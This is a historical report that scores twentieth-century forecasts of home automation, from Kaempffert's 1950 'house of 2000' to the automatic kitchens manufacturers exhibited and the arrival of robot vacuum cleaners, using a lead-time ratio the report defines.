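# The track record of twentieth-century forecasts about domestic automation

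## What was forecast for the home, and how a forecast can be scored

Domestic automation means machines or software doing work in the home that a person would otherwise do, such as cleaning, cooking, shopping, keeping household accounts and finding information. A set of French prints from 1910 showed the year 2000 with multi-armed mechanical helpers, and io9's *How our predictions for the Year 2000 changed throughout the 20th Century*, a timeline of such visions, places their great boom in the 1950s. Over the next half-century, magazines, appliance makers, engineers, panels of experts and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) promised household robots, kitchens that cook by themselves, home computers and machines that hold a conversation. Many of these forecasts gave dates, most of which have passed, so anyone can now check them against events after deciding what counts as coming true.

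### The home of 1950 and the people who forecast its future

Most of the forecasters had an American home in mind. In 1950 the Census Bureau counted electric light in 94.0% of dwellings, up from 78.7% in 1940. Over the same decade, the share of occupied homes with mechanical refrigerators rose from 44% to 80%. Plumbing was less widespread than electricity. The Census Bureau found a private flush toilet in 71% of dwellings and a private bath or shower in 69%, and only 43% of farm homes had running water piped indoors. Half of occupied homes had central heating. A writer imagining the year 2000 in 1950 had just seen refrigerator ownership nearly double in a decade that included a world war, so it is easy to see why the next machine seemed close.

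The work to be automated was what economists call home production, meaning unpaid tasks that a family could pay an outsider to do. It usually includes meals, cleaning, laundry, care of family members, shopping and household management. Full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on it, according to the diary studies from the 1920s to the 1950s compiled in Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008). By 1960, machines had taken over much of the heavy labour. As the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan recounts in *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the gas or electric range had replaced the coal stove, the washer had replaced the washboard, and a pump and a tap had replaced the bucket and the well. The remaining work was largely the carrying, sorting, folding and deciding done between the machines, which the boldest forecasters expected to be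 automated next.

The forecasters came from several trades and had different reasons for looking ahead. Journalists wanted to entertain readers. In February 1950, *Popular Mechanics* described an invented family, the Dobsons, living in the suburbs of the year 2000. Manufacturers wanted to sell goods. As early as 1918, General Electric was advertising the vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it would never quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. Research institutes that advised government polled experts about the coming decades because planners had to commit money years in advance. AI researchers forecast the progress of their own field, which they knew best but also had an interest in promoting.

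Geels and Smit, in *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures*, observe that images of the future always accompany technology. When a technology is new, people guess what form it will take and what place it will have in society. Once it is established, they expect its current line of development to continue indefinitely. Forecasts of household robots were of the first kind, and forecasts of ever more automatic kitchens were of the second. Hong (2021), in *Technofutures in Stasis*, argues that designers and companies keep recycling the same futures, including the robot vacuum cleaner, along with old, unexamined assumptions about gender and the family. A promise repeated every decade with a new date has to be scored as several forecasts, each with its own deadline.

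### A machine, its spread and its effect

Someone who predicted in 1900 that electricity would do the laundry might have meant that electric washers would go on sale, that most families would own one, or that laundry would take less time. Makers were selling powered household washers by the 1910s. In 1926 just over a quarter of families in Zanesville, Ohio, had an electric one, and by 1941, according to Cowan, 52% of American households either owned a machine or could use one in their building. But laundry did not take less time. Housewives spent 5.8 hours a week on it in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Families that had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry started doing the work themselves, and people began to change sheets and shirts more often.

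The spread of a product from first sale to ordinary households is called diffusion, and its pace varies so much that the date a machine appeared is a poor guide to when it will be common. The encyclopedia entry *Electrification, Household* traces the dishwasher, the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner to the 1850s and 1860s. In a table from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001*, dishwashers were in 37% of homes in 1980 and did not reach 50% until 1997, well over a century after their invention. Microwave ovens, in the same table, went from 14% of homes in 1980 to 61% in 1987.

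Ownership is also a generous measure, because some households don't regularly use the appliances they own. In its 2024 survey, EIA found dishwashers in 99.5 million of 132.5 million American homes, or three quarters, but 19 million of the households with one did not run it in a typical week.

### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast begins with four facts: the year it was made, the year it was made for, the job to be done, and the machine that was to do it. The lead time is the number of years between the two dates. A forecast that a machine would only exist comes true when the machine first goes on sale to the public, so a prototype at an exhibition does not count. A forecast that a machine would be common comes true when half of households have one. Forecasts about effects on daily life, such as the hours that housework takes, have to be checked against studies of how people spend their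 time rather than sales or ownership figures.

The lead-time ratio then compares the wait with the promise:

lead-time ratio = (year of arrival − year of forecast) ÷ (year named − year of forecast)

A ratio of 1 means the development arrived exactly on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as the forecaster expected. Each forecast gets one of five timing marks.

| Timing mark | Condition |
|---|---|
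| Early | Ratio below 0.75 |
| On time | Ratio from 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Late | Ratio above 1.25 |
| Not yet | Unfulfilled in 2026, with people still working on it |
| Abandoned | Unfulfilled, and nobody pursues it any longer |

A separate form mark records whether the job is done by the kind of machine the forecaster described or by a different one. Timing is judged by when the job was automated, whatever the machine, so a forecaster can be right about timing and wrong about form, or the reverse. The distinction matters most for robots. A general-purpose household robot is one machine that can do many different physical chores in an ordinary home, while a single-task appliance, such as a dishwasher or a robot vacuum cleaner, does one. If someone forecast a robot that cleans, cooks and makes the beds, the job is the whole set of chores, and a robot vacuum cleaner does only a fraction of it.

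In an invented example, an engineer writes in 1960 that a window-cleaning robot will be in the shops by 1980 and in most homes by 1990. These count as two forecasts. If the first such robot goes on sale in 1988, the first forecast had a lead time of 20 years and took 28 to come true. Its ratio is 28 ÷ 20 = 1.4, so it is marked late, with the form as described. If only one home in ten has the robot by 2026, the second forecast, which had a lead time of 30 years, is still unfulfilled after 66. Its ratio is at least 66 ÷ 30 = 2.2, and it is marked "not yet". If instead a glazier starts selling glass with a self-cleaning coating in 1978, the job has arrived after 18 years and the ratio for existence is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9, so the engineer was on time about the job, although a different product does it.

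An "at least" figure is a minimum that rises every year the predicted thing fails to appear, and it depends heavily on how far ahead the forecaster looked. If both remain unfulfilled in 2026, a prediction made in 1950 for 2000 has a minimum of only 1.52 (76 ÷ 50), while one made in 1985 for 1995 has a minimum of 4.1 (41 ÷ 10). The second forecast has certainly missed by a wide margin relative to the time it allowed, but the first may turn out to have missed by a wider one.

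The ratio also allows long forecasts a wider margin of error. A forecast with a 20-year lead time counts as "on time" if the product arrives between the 15th and 25th years. With a 50-year lead time, the window is 25 years wide. That is lenient, though few people would fault a 1950 forecast about 2000 for being ten years off. The ratio is strict for short forecasts. A product promised in five years that arrives eight years late scores 2.6.

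Forecasts can also be scored by expert judgment. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts rated a famous list of 100 predictions from 1967 on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" Such a scale can give more credit to daring predictions, whereas the lead-time ratio gives a safe prediction that comes true on schedule the same score as an astonishing one. The ratio's advantage is that readers who disagree with a score can see which date they dispute.

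### Wording, missing dates and selection

The rule works only on forecasts specific enough to test, and many are not. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). It is a 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks how many services are "many", how widely people must use them, and whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Depending on the answers, the prediction could be true of 1975 or false of today. A less vague forecast appears in a 1982 *New York Times* article, in which the futurist Peter Schwartz expected that by 2000 you would be able to communicate electronically with everything in your home, from the door lock to the stove. If "you" means a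 keen buyer, this is a forecast of existence. If it means the ordinary householder, it is a forecast of spread, which is far more demanding. Where the wording allows either reading, the forecast is counted here as one of existence, the more generous choice.

Compound forecasts are also hard to score. *Tomorrow's Home*, a 1981 children's book by Neil Ardley, follows a child through one morning, and Smithsonian Magazine's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow* reprints the passage. The home computer draws the curtains, wakes the child and displays the news and the mail. An electronic servant brings breakfast in bed, and a machine in the bathroom washes and tones the body. News and mail on a screen reached ordinary homes long ago, but the automatic body-washer did not. Each job in a compound forecast needs its own score, because calling the whole morning "half right" would hide the fact that the information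 arrived and the physical help did not keep pace.

The second defect in Ardley's morning passage is that it names no year. A forecast without a date can never be late, because its author can always ask for more time. Words like "soon" and "tomorrow" are just as hard to measure, whereas "within ten years" sets a lead time of ten years. Undated forecasts can still receive a form mark, and a note of the year the thing arrived if it did, but they get no ratio.

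Selection bias is the hardest problem to avoid because it arises before anyone begins scoring. Old predictions mostly reach modern readers through collections, whose compilers choose what is striking. Popular Science's *An electric cow, a robot mailman, and other automatons we overestimated* revisits "some of the stranger robotic inventions" in the magazine's own back issues. The io9 timeline took many of its entries from Paleofuture, a blog about past visions of the future, so those entries had been selected twice. Writers arguing for a position are even more selective. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting are purely anecdotal, with those who think it possible listing predictions that look prescient and those who doubt it listing spectacular failures. Both sorts of collection leave out unremarkable forecasts, such as that of a trade analyst who expected a few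 more dishwashers each year and was roughly right.

Repeated quotation can also strip a remark of its context. Ken Olsen, co-founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, reportedly told a World Future Society meeting in Boston in 1977 that he saw no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home. The line has become a stock example of expert blindness. Snopes, a fact-checking site, objects that quoting it without the rest of the talk misleads readers about what he meant. O'Toole (2017), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, and several fellow researchers tracked down the early printed versions, some of which appeared in the magazine *Creative Computing*. Scoring only the famous sentence would measure how anthologies quoted Olsen rather than what he forecast.

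### The nine cases

The following sections score Waldemar Kaempffert's 1950 portrait of the year 2000, the automatic kitchens that manufacturers exhibited, the robot housemaids of Meredith Thring and Isaac Asimov, the forecasts of an expert panel convened by the RAND Corporation in 1964, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list, John McCarthy's forecast of the home computer, the talking assistant, the personal robots of the 1980s, and the old promise that machines would end housework. Each case has identifiable forecasters and claims specific enough to test in whole or in part, and the selection includes at least one example of each kind of forecaster. The RAND list and Kahn and Wiener's list are especially useful because both were fixed in advance, including the tedious items, so no later editor chose which forecasts to keep.

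These nine forecasts are well known, some because they were vivid or because they failed. Since they were chosen in hindsight, they can show which kinds of error recur and whether forecasters were worse at predicting dates than machines, but not how often forecasts in general succeed. Items in the same list are also hardly independent, since the same people wrote them in the same mood. The forecasts are all American or British, and most are by men describing work that mostly women did.

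Nearly all studies of this kind also leave out technologies that arrived without being predicted by any of the forecasters they examine. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes this omission as perhaps its most serious limitation. The same limitation applies to studies of forecasts about the home. Measuring what forecasters overlooked would mean starting from things people now own, such as the microwave oven, and searching backwards for anyone who predicted them.

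## Waldemar Kaempffert's house of the year 2000, described in 1950

In February 1950, *Popular Mechanics* published "Miracles You'll See in the Next Fifty Years" by Waldemar Kaempffert, science editor of *The New York Times* and a former editor of *Popular Science Monthly*. He took a cautious approach, writing that a forecaster who kept to inventions already "being hatched in the laboratory" would not wander far from reality. The article, which Amusing Planet reprints in full, also covers helicopters, hurricanes and cancer, but its household predictions are specific enough to check one by one.

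### The Dobsons at home

Joe and Jane Dobson live in Tottenville, an invented suburb of 100,000 people. Their eight-room house has light-metal walls four inches thick and a central core that contains the plumbing, electric range and air conditioning. Joe paid $5,000 for it, furniture included, and it will last about 25 years. Wood, brick and stone have become too expensive to build with.

In Kaempffert's house, Jane cleans by turning a hose on everything. The upholstery, rugs, curtains and floors are synthetic or waterproof, the water runs down a drain in the middle of the floor, and a blast of hot air dries the room. She washes no dishes, because the plates dissolve in superheated water and two dozen new ones cost a dollar. Only "a few die-hards" still roast or broil their own meat. Everyone else buys it frozen and partly cooked, and soup and milk also come as frozen bricks. Jane's "electronic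 stove" thaws a half-grilled steak in eight seconds and finishes it in two more minutes. A meal of several courses that people in Tottenville consider elaborate takes her half an hour at most. Some of her food is made from sawdust or wood pulp, and factories turn discarded paper tablecloths and rayon underwear into candy. She does much of her shopping by a television linked to the telephone, with shop staff holding up fabrics for her.

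The house contains no robot and no computer. Kaempffert told his readers that it was less mechanised than they might suppose, "chiefly because of the progress made by the synthetic chemists". He predicted automatic machinery in the factory, where punched rolls of paper would direct the machine tools. He expected new materials to get rid of the chores at home.

Kaempffert made all these forecasts 50 years ahead, so they count as on time if they came true between mid-1987 and mid-2012. The test is whether half of American households had what he described, because he meant the Dobsons to be typical, and neighbours in Tottenville gossip about anyone who lives differently. Most of the dates below come from *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*, a US government series covering 1978 to 2005. "None" in the last column means nothing yet does the job.

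| Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stove in every home | Microwave ovens in half of homes by about 1986 | Early (0.72) | As forecast |
| Elaborate meal in half an hour | Possible with a microwave and ready-made courses by about 1986 | Early (0.72) | As forecast |
| Frozen, part-cooked food replaces home cooking | Most homes still cook every day | Not yet (at least 1.52) | None |
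| Living room cleaned with a hose | One inventor built such a house | Abandoned | None |
| Plates that dissolve, so no dishwashers | Dishwashers in half of homes by 1997 | On time (0.94) | Different |
| Food from sawdust and wood pulp | Minor ingredients only | Not yet (at least 1.52) | None |
| Shopping by television and telephone | Home computers in half of homes by about 2000 | On time (1.0) | Different |
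| Furnished house for $5,000, built to last 25 years | Ordinary houses cost far more and last far longer | Not yet (at least 1.52) | None |
| Central air conditioning | In half of homes by about 1998 | On time (0.96) | As forecast |

Of the nine forecasts, five had come true by about 2000 and the other four still have not. The "elaborate" half-hour meal counts as correct on a generous reading, as a claim about what the stove and frozen food would make possible, since Kaempffert never defined "elaborate". He was right that most families would stop washing dishes by hand at about the end of the century, but he specifically ruled out the dishwasher, the machine that made this possible.

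### The electronic stove and the frozen steak

The machine Kaempffert described already existed. Percy Spencer, an engineer at the electronics company Raytheon, had filed a patent in 1945 for heating food with microwaves, using the magnetron, a tube that wartime engineers had developed for radar. In 1947 the company brought out the Radarange, an oven for commercial kitchens. It stood 1.7 metres tall and weighed 340 kilograms (Marsh, 2022, *Always Break Yolks*). *Modern Gadgets*, a 1948 New Zealand newspaper item, lists novelties for American housewives, including a stove that cooked frozen food in 15 seconds.

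Those times were too optimistic. Thawing a half-pound steak takes roughly 60 kilojoules, so an oven would have to deliver more than 7 kilowatts to do it in eight seconds. The Radarange that a previous owner installed in Marsh's kitchen in 1980 delivered 700 watts and would have needed about a minute and a half.

Household sales of microwave ovens began in 1955, when the stove maker Tappan, under licence from Raytheon, offered a wall-mounted model for $1,295. Tappan made 34 in the first year and had sold 1,396 when production ended in 1964. In 1967 Amana, which Raytheon had bought two years earlier, launched a countertop model at $495. Even so, fewer than 1% of households owned a microwave in 1971, according to Liegey's *Hedonic Quality Adjustment Methods For Microwave Ovens In the U.S. CPI*, a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

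Fear was an obstacle as well as price. Wayne Small, who had sold appliances in California since the 1970s, told the Los Angeles Times (*Micro Raves*, 1997) that customers heard "radar" in the name and thought of radiation. Some worried that a badly closed door would make them sterile. *The Other Kitchen Debate* (2022) traces the public argument over the ovens' safety through the 1970s and early 1980s. The argument faded as Cold War tension eased and record numbers of women took paid jobs.

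Ownership then rose quickly, from 8% of households in 1978 to 34% in 1984, 61% in 1987 and 79% in 1990. A straight line between the 1984 and 1987 surveys crosses 50% at about 1986, which gives a lead-time ratio of (1986 − 1950) ÷ 50 = 0.72. Liegey puts ownership at only 25% in 1986, which is hard to reconcile with the 34% that government surveyors found in 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microwaves, more microwaves, and more microwaves* gives an industry estimate of two thirds, which fits the government surveys better. If Liegey's figure were right, half of homes would have had a microwave by about 1988, and the ratio would be 0.76, just inside "on time". Either way, most homes had Kaempffert's stove by 2000.

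Kaempffert expected the microwave oven to replace the old stove, but it did not. The Saturday Evening Post (2017) describes a 1968 advertisement that showed a whole turkey and a lobster beside the Radarange and promised "No more slaving over a hot stove." But microwaves do not char or crisp food. Marsh describes a colleague's biscuits, which stayed white outside while the inside turned to charcoal. Kaempffert's steak would have avoided the problem, since the factory had half-grilled it before freezing. The food industry did adapt to the oven. Swanson, long a maker of frozen dinners, changed from aluminium trays to ones that worked in both microwave and conventional ovens.

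People kept cooking. In EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026), 95% of homes use a microwave, yet 74% cook at least one hot meal a day and only 1% cook none. Some of those meals may be frozen trays, because the survey does not ask what went into them. But 77% of homes with a range use its cooktop at least four times a week, which frozen trays are less likely to explain. Frozen food did not take over the house either. The share of homes with a separate freezer fell from 38% in 1980 to 32% in 2005, although most refrigerators have a freezer compartment. McRae (2006), in *Futurologists of the past*, judges Kaempffert more favorably, pointing out that many Americans and Britons now assemble meals from supermarket packs or telephone for a takeaway. That is a fair description, but Kaempffert predicted that cooking would be only a memory among the old.

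### Why nobody hoses down the living room

Materials for a washable room were on sale or in testing before Kaempffert wrote. *New Plastic Materials Have Many Advantages*, in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times* of March 1947, describes American nursery furniture covered in a woven plastic called Velon, which survived children climbing on it all day and a hosing every night. In PBS's *Interview with Historian Jeffrey Meikle*, Meikle says the plastics industry, trying to repair a reputation damaged by shoddy wartime goods, promised women they could practically clean a plastic-filled house with a garden hose. Kaempffert was repeating the industry's sales pitch as well as presenting his own idea.

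Frances Gabe, an Oregon inventor, built a house like the one Kaempffert described. Fed up with housework, she one day hosed fig jam off a wall. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Self-Cleaning Home Was Essentially a ‘Floor-to-Ceiling Dishwasher’*, she then spent more than a decade fitting her home with 68 devices, including ceiling sprinklers that sprayed soap and water, varnished floors with drains, and hot-air vents. A full wash took less than an hour, according to the *New York Times* obituary that Archinect quotes. Gabe received a patent in 1984 and toured museums, universities and women's clubs with a scale model, but nobody else ever lived in a self-cleaning house. By 2002 the running costs had used up her savings and her patents had lapsed.

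Gabe's house shows fairly clearly the problem with the idea, which is that everything in a washable room has to be washable. She kept books in waterproof jackets and papers in plastic, and her furniture had to shed water. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mrs. Gabe and her self-cleaning house* reports that she did without curtains and rugs because they collect dirt, and that the bed needed a cover before each wash. A family could not try the system a little at a time, because it needed sloping floors and drains, and one ordinary armchair or uncovered radio would have ruined the arrangement. By contrast, a vacuum cleaner works in any house with a socket, and from 1967 a microwave could stand on an existing kitchen counter.

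People also came to dislike the materials. Meikle says that by the 1960s young Americans associated plastic with toys that broke on Christmas morning, and the word came to mean fake. Judy Wajcman, a sociologist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, suspected that male engineers had never made a self-cleaning house a high priority. That may be why no large company developed one, but it does not explain why Gabe's audiences, many of them women who did the cleaning, did not start building such houses.

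### Kaempffert's warning about vested interests

Kaempffert allowed for delay. He wrote that "the only obstacles to accurate prophecy" were vested interests, which might hold progress back for economic reasons, along with tradition, conservatism, union policies and legislation. These are all outside forces that slow the adoption of a good invention. He did not allow for buyers reasonably deciding that they didn't want it.

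Kaempffert's warning fits the microwave oven best. Cost, public suspicion and arguments over regulation held the oven back for more than 20 years, though it still reached most homes before 2000. The warning fits the hose much less well, because the vested interest there, the plastics industry, was on his side. People's attachment to wool rugs and wooden tables counts as "conservatism" only if one assumes that the plastic room was better.

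The dissolving plates would have been expensive at Kaempffert's own prices. A family of four using one plate each at three meals a day would need 12 plates, costing 50 cents a day. Over the 25-year life of the house, that comes to about $4,560, nearly as much as the house and its furniture cost. A dishwasher and a set of china would have been far cheaper, so the plates could have failed on price without any lobby opposing them.

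The warning also makes the forecast harder to test. Kaempffert did not say which items the obstacles might delay, or by how long, so a defender could blame any miss on them. In the University of Houston's *Fifty Years in the Future*, the engineer John Lienhard argues instead that forecasters extrapolate and so cannot allow for inventions nobody has made yet. That explains why the only computer he finds in the article forecasts the weather, but it explains little about the living room, where no later invention made the hose obsolete. McRae comes closer when he says that technology is fairly easy to project but its social consequences are very hard to project. Kaempffert's household technology was mostly sound, and his mistakes were about what people would like to live with. He also assumed that Jane would do the cleaning, a point The Society Pages' *Because everything in her home is waterproof*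 makes about the original picture of a housewife with her hose.

### The Associated Press forecast of December 1950

Ten months later the Associated Press distributed "How Experts Think We'll Live in 2000 A.D." Older Than Me (2008) transcribes the article from a North Carolina newspaper of 27 December. The experts were thirteen of the agency's own specialist reporters, who drew on outside authorities but wrote the piece themselves.

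The economics section has a housewife using an electronic stove to cook roast beef in less time than it takes to set the table. Kaempffert's forecast of a half-grilled steak was more careful. The instructions Marsh found with her 1980 Radarange give a roast 15 minutes on full power and another 45 on a lower setting. The construction section has householders operating their windows and coffee pots with a fingertip or by whispering into an intercom. The Dobsons' house has no voice control. Nobody seems to have reconciled the sections. Dorothy Roe, who covered women's affairs, expected the woman of 2000 to carry food capsules in her slacks and eat them instead of meat and potatoes, while the economics section had her cooking roast beef.

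Roe also expected the woman of 2000 to be over six feet tall, with muscles like a truck driver's. But she thought this woman would probably be doing "a man's job" and would be in the high-level groups of finance, business and government. Kaempffert was right about the stove, but he pictured Jane Dobson at home using it.

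## The automatic kitchens that manufacturers exhibited in the 1950s and 1960s

Kaempffert described his kitchen only in words, but from the 1940s to the 1960s manufacturers built full-size kitchens of the future and exhibited them, with a demonstrator to press the buttons. In 1944 the Libbey-Owens-Ford Glass Company sent three copies of its "Kitchen of Tomorrow" around American department stores. More than 1.6 million people reportedly saw them, according to *Kitchens of the Future* (2010), written for an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Because these kitchens were built, one can check both whether their machines worked and whether the forecasts came true.

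### Five exhibits

General Motors, which owned the appliance maker Frigidaire, showed kitchens at Motorama, its travelling car show. In the 1954 kitchen, cabinets slid down at a wave of the hand and an oven rose from the counter at the press of a button. In the 1956 kitchen, the cook fed a punched card into an IBM recipe file, which displayed a picture of the dish, dispensed the ingredients and, according to Popular Science (2010), started preparing it. A rotating unit stored dry, chilled and frozen food. In the accompanying film, *Design for Dreaming*, a woman puts a cake in a glass-domed oven, goes off to enjoy herself and returns to find it iced, with its candles lit. Holliday (2001), in *Kitchen Technologies*, reports 275,316 visitors in the show's first six days in New York and more than 8 million viewers for the film.

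RCA and Whirlpool's "Miracle Kitchen" opened in 1956 and toured the United States. The housewife sat at a "planning center", where buttons brought up menus and a list of the food in stock. Another button sent out a floor cleaner. In Whirlpool's script, which Rare Historical Photos reprints, the machine vacuums, scrubs and rinses the floor, then returns to its niche, empties its waste and recharges itself. A serving cart rolls to the table, collects the dirty dishes and washes them.

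Monsanto, a chemical company, opened its plastic House of the Future at Disneyland in June 1957. Pushing a button brought three refrigerators, a microwave oven and an ultrasonic dishwasher into view. The house was set in 1986 and had an imaginary family, according to ASME's *What the House Of Tomorrow Can Teach Us Today*.

Philco-Ford, the appliance and electronics business that Ford had bought in 1961, made the film *1999 A.D.* in 1967. In it, a mother asks the kitchen computer for lunch. The computer rejects her husband's cheeseburger because it would exceed his calorie allowance and suggests cold roast beef instead. Two minutes later, the refrigerator has fed frozen portions into a microwave oven and the family is eating. On 12 March 1967, the newsreader Walter Cronkite presented the home of 2001 on CBS television, with the same Philco-Ford house as his set. Smithsonian Magazine's *3D-TV,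 Automated Cooking and Robot Housemaids* transcribes the programme. Cronkite's "automatic chef" takes orders from a typewriter or punched cards, and a machine moulds plastic plates for each meal, then melts them down along with the leftovers.

### The person behind the mirror

A hidden operator watched the room and steered Whirlpool's floor cleaner and dishwasher by radio. "They had a two-way mirror with a person sitting behind it", says Joe Maxwell, who worked on the kitchen for the Detroit design firm Sundberg-Ferar, in Gizmodo's *The 1950s ‘Miracle Kitchen’ Of The Future Had Its Own Roomba*. Maxwell's son Tom writes in Indy Week that other people also moved the things the demonstrator seemed to control by waving her hand.

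Both accounts depend on one man's memory, about half a century later. Still, he helped design the kitchen, was proud of it, and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was. Whirlpool's engineers had at least worked on the problem. In November 1957 Donald G. Moore applied for a patent on "perambulating kitchen appliances" and the means of controlling them, and he received it in 1961. In the film, the presenter says that electrical tracks under the floor guide the dishwasher. So the machines could move, but at exhibitions they needed a person to drive them remotely, which is now called teleoperation.

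The other exhibits mixed working machines with pretence. The microwave ovens were real, but the ultrasonic dishwasher is harder to judge. *New Gadgets For Kitchen Aid Interest Women At U.S. Shows*, a New Zealand newspaper report of March 1956 in Papers Past, describes a General Motors model that washed, dried and sterilised six dishes in three minutes. But the MIT Alumni Association's *Houses*, reporting a talk by a curator at the university's museum, calls the one in the Monsanto house "not effective". Monsanto's kitchen also had a place for food preserved by gamma rays, which Eichler Network's *Plastic Fantastic Living* lists among advances that were "theoretical only". Cronkite told viewers that he was sitting in a mock-up.

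### Advertisements as forecasts

Whirlpool writes in its own history that the tour was meant to attract consumers by "showing them the future." Monsanto wanted a new market for plastic. Holliday notes that the strategy seems odd at first, since an impressive kitchen of the future might discourage people from buying a current one. She argues that the exhibits presented companies as allies working on women's behalf, which made current appliances look like the latest stage of a steady advance.

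Automatic kitchens became a matter of national prestige in 1959, when the US government took the Miracle Kitchen to the American National Exhibition in Moscow. Dwell's *Domestic Democracy* reproduces a publicity caption from that February, which promised that household chores "will be gone" for the American housewife. Vice President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had their famous argument in a different kitchen at the exhibition, built by General Electric. Khrushchev predicted that the Soviets would have all the same things in a few years, according to *Nixon vs. Khrushchev* (2015) from ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history.

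There are good reasons not to score such displays. Most gave no date, and the Miracle Kitchen's presenter called it "a laboratory of kitchen ideas for the future". Cronkite said only that meals "could be almost fully automatic", and *House of Tomorrow* records that Philco-Ford's press release used the phrase "practical fantasies". The exhibits also did not necessarily reflect what the companies expected. Maxwell had designed a carousel refrigerator for Whirlpool. After he left in the early 1960s, the company's product manager wrote to him that Whirlpool had not produced it because it was too far ahead of competitors' models to win broad acceptance. Whirlpool is therefore unlikely to have been planning to sell a dishwasher that moved to the table by itself.

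But the press told the public to expect these machines. In November 1959 James C. G. Conniff described RCA's automated house in *Mechanix Illustrated* (reprinted in edited form in *HECK and Robot Floor Cleaner*). He wrote that "all of these electronic miracles are in existence" and that readers' wives would run their homes by push-button "in a few short years". In 1967 the *Fresno Bee* asked whether the computerised lunch was a fantasy and answered, "Not according to the Philco-Ford Corporation" (the article is in Gizmodo's *Computer May Rule Household in 1999 A.D. (1967)*). Manufacturers also knew more than their audiences about what was feasible, and could choose to build the machines themselves. Leaving out their claims would remove some of the most widely seen forecasts of the period and make the record look better than it was.

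The fairest approach is to score the dated predictions that companies and their publicists made to the public, and to treat the result as a measure of how far promotion can be trusted. The result is weak evidence of what the engineers privately believed, since Maxwell, for example, knew that a person was driving the cleaner.

### How the functions scored

For each function, the table uses the most specific version that has a date. The Monsanto and Philco-Ford kitchens belonged to families presented as living in the future, but only dishwashing is scored by when it reached half of homes, because dishwashers were already on sale in 1957. Every other function is scored by when it first went on sale.

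| Function | Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled floor cleaner | RCA, 1959, "in a few short years" | On sale in 2001 | Late (8.4, taking "a few" as five) | As forecast |
| Automatic dishwashing | Monsanto, 1957, for 1986 | In half of homes by 1997 | Late (1.38) | Different |
| Push-button menus | Philco-Ford, 1967, for 1999 | Recipe and diet software on sale before 1999 | Early or on time (at most 1.0) | Different |
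| Cooking from a punched card | Cronkite, 1967, for 2001 | Only parts of the job automated | Not yet (at least 1.74) | None |
| Food store that supplies the oven | Philco-Ford, 1967, for 1999 | Refrigerators can list some of their contents | Not yet (at least 1.84) | None |

The predictions about menus came true because menus are information, though people look up recipes and count calories on general-purpose computers and phones rather than at a kitchen console. Automatic cooking and food storage depended on moving food from a shelf to a pan, and progress there has been much slower. Ovens that set their own time and temperature from a scanned packet are on sale, as are a few countertop cookers that add and stir ingredients a person has loaded. The ovens do not ice cakes, and neither kind of machine fetches the food or clears up.

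The dishwasher, by contrast, was already a product. In January 1950 *Popular Science* featured one at $169.50 with rotating jets that cleaned both sides of a plate, and water jets of that general kind became standard instead of ultrasound. Few households were ready for one. *McCall's* magazine ran a kitchen contest in 1943–44 that drew almost 12,000 entries. Holliday reports that 1% of the entrants had an electric dishwasher, about 15% had ever used one, and almost a quarter had no hot water at home. Two thirds preferred a conventional modern kitchen to the futuristic one, perhaps because even the conventional one was more than they could afford. Dishwashers reached half of homes 11 years after the Monsanto family was supposed to be living with one, whereas the microwave oven in the same kitchen was almost exactly on schedule.

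Whirlpool's presenter promised that the dishes "even put themselves away", but no kitchen in ordinary use does this. She gave no date, so this report calculates no ratio for the claim.

### From the Miracle Kitchen to the Roomba

Electrolux, the Swedish appliance maker, showed a prototype robot vacuum cleaner on BBC television in 1997. In November 2001, 42 years after Conniff's article, it announced that the finished machine, the Trilobite, would be in Swedish shops within weeks, at an expected 1,500 euros (Electrolux's *World's first automatic vacuum cleaner soon in shops*). If "a few short years" means five, the lead-time ratio is 42 ÷ 5 = 8.4. A different guess would change the ratio, but the forecast would count as on time only if "a few" meant at least 34 years.

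The first successful product was the Roomba, which the American company iRobot launched on 18 September 2002 at $199.95 (iRobot, 2002), roughly a seventh of the Trilobite's price. iRobot had mostly built military and research robots before then. By 2004 it had sold a million Roombas, according to Fortune's *The history of the Roomba* (2013).

The two machines navigated differently. The Trilobite sensed obstacles by ultrasound. It first followed the walls to map the room roughly and estimate how long cleaning would take, then crossed the floor, changing course whenever it detected something ahead. Owners laid magnetic strips to keep it off the stairs. When its battery ran low, it returned to its charger, then finished the job after recharging.

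The first Roomba had only 512 bytes of working memory, according to *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)* (2021), part of Stanford's AI100 study of AI. That was far too little to store a useful map of a room, so the robot followed a few simple rules for responding to its sensors. It moved outward in a spiral until its bumper touched something, followed the wall for a while, then started another spiral or made some straight runs. When sensors underneath detected the edge of a stair, it turned away. iRobot estimated that over time it would cover each part of the room two to five times. It could not tell whether the floor was clean, and kept going until someone switched it off or the battery ran out. Many later models use cameras or lasers to map the room and then clean in orderly rows.

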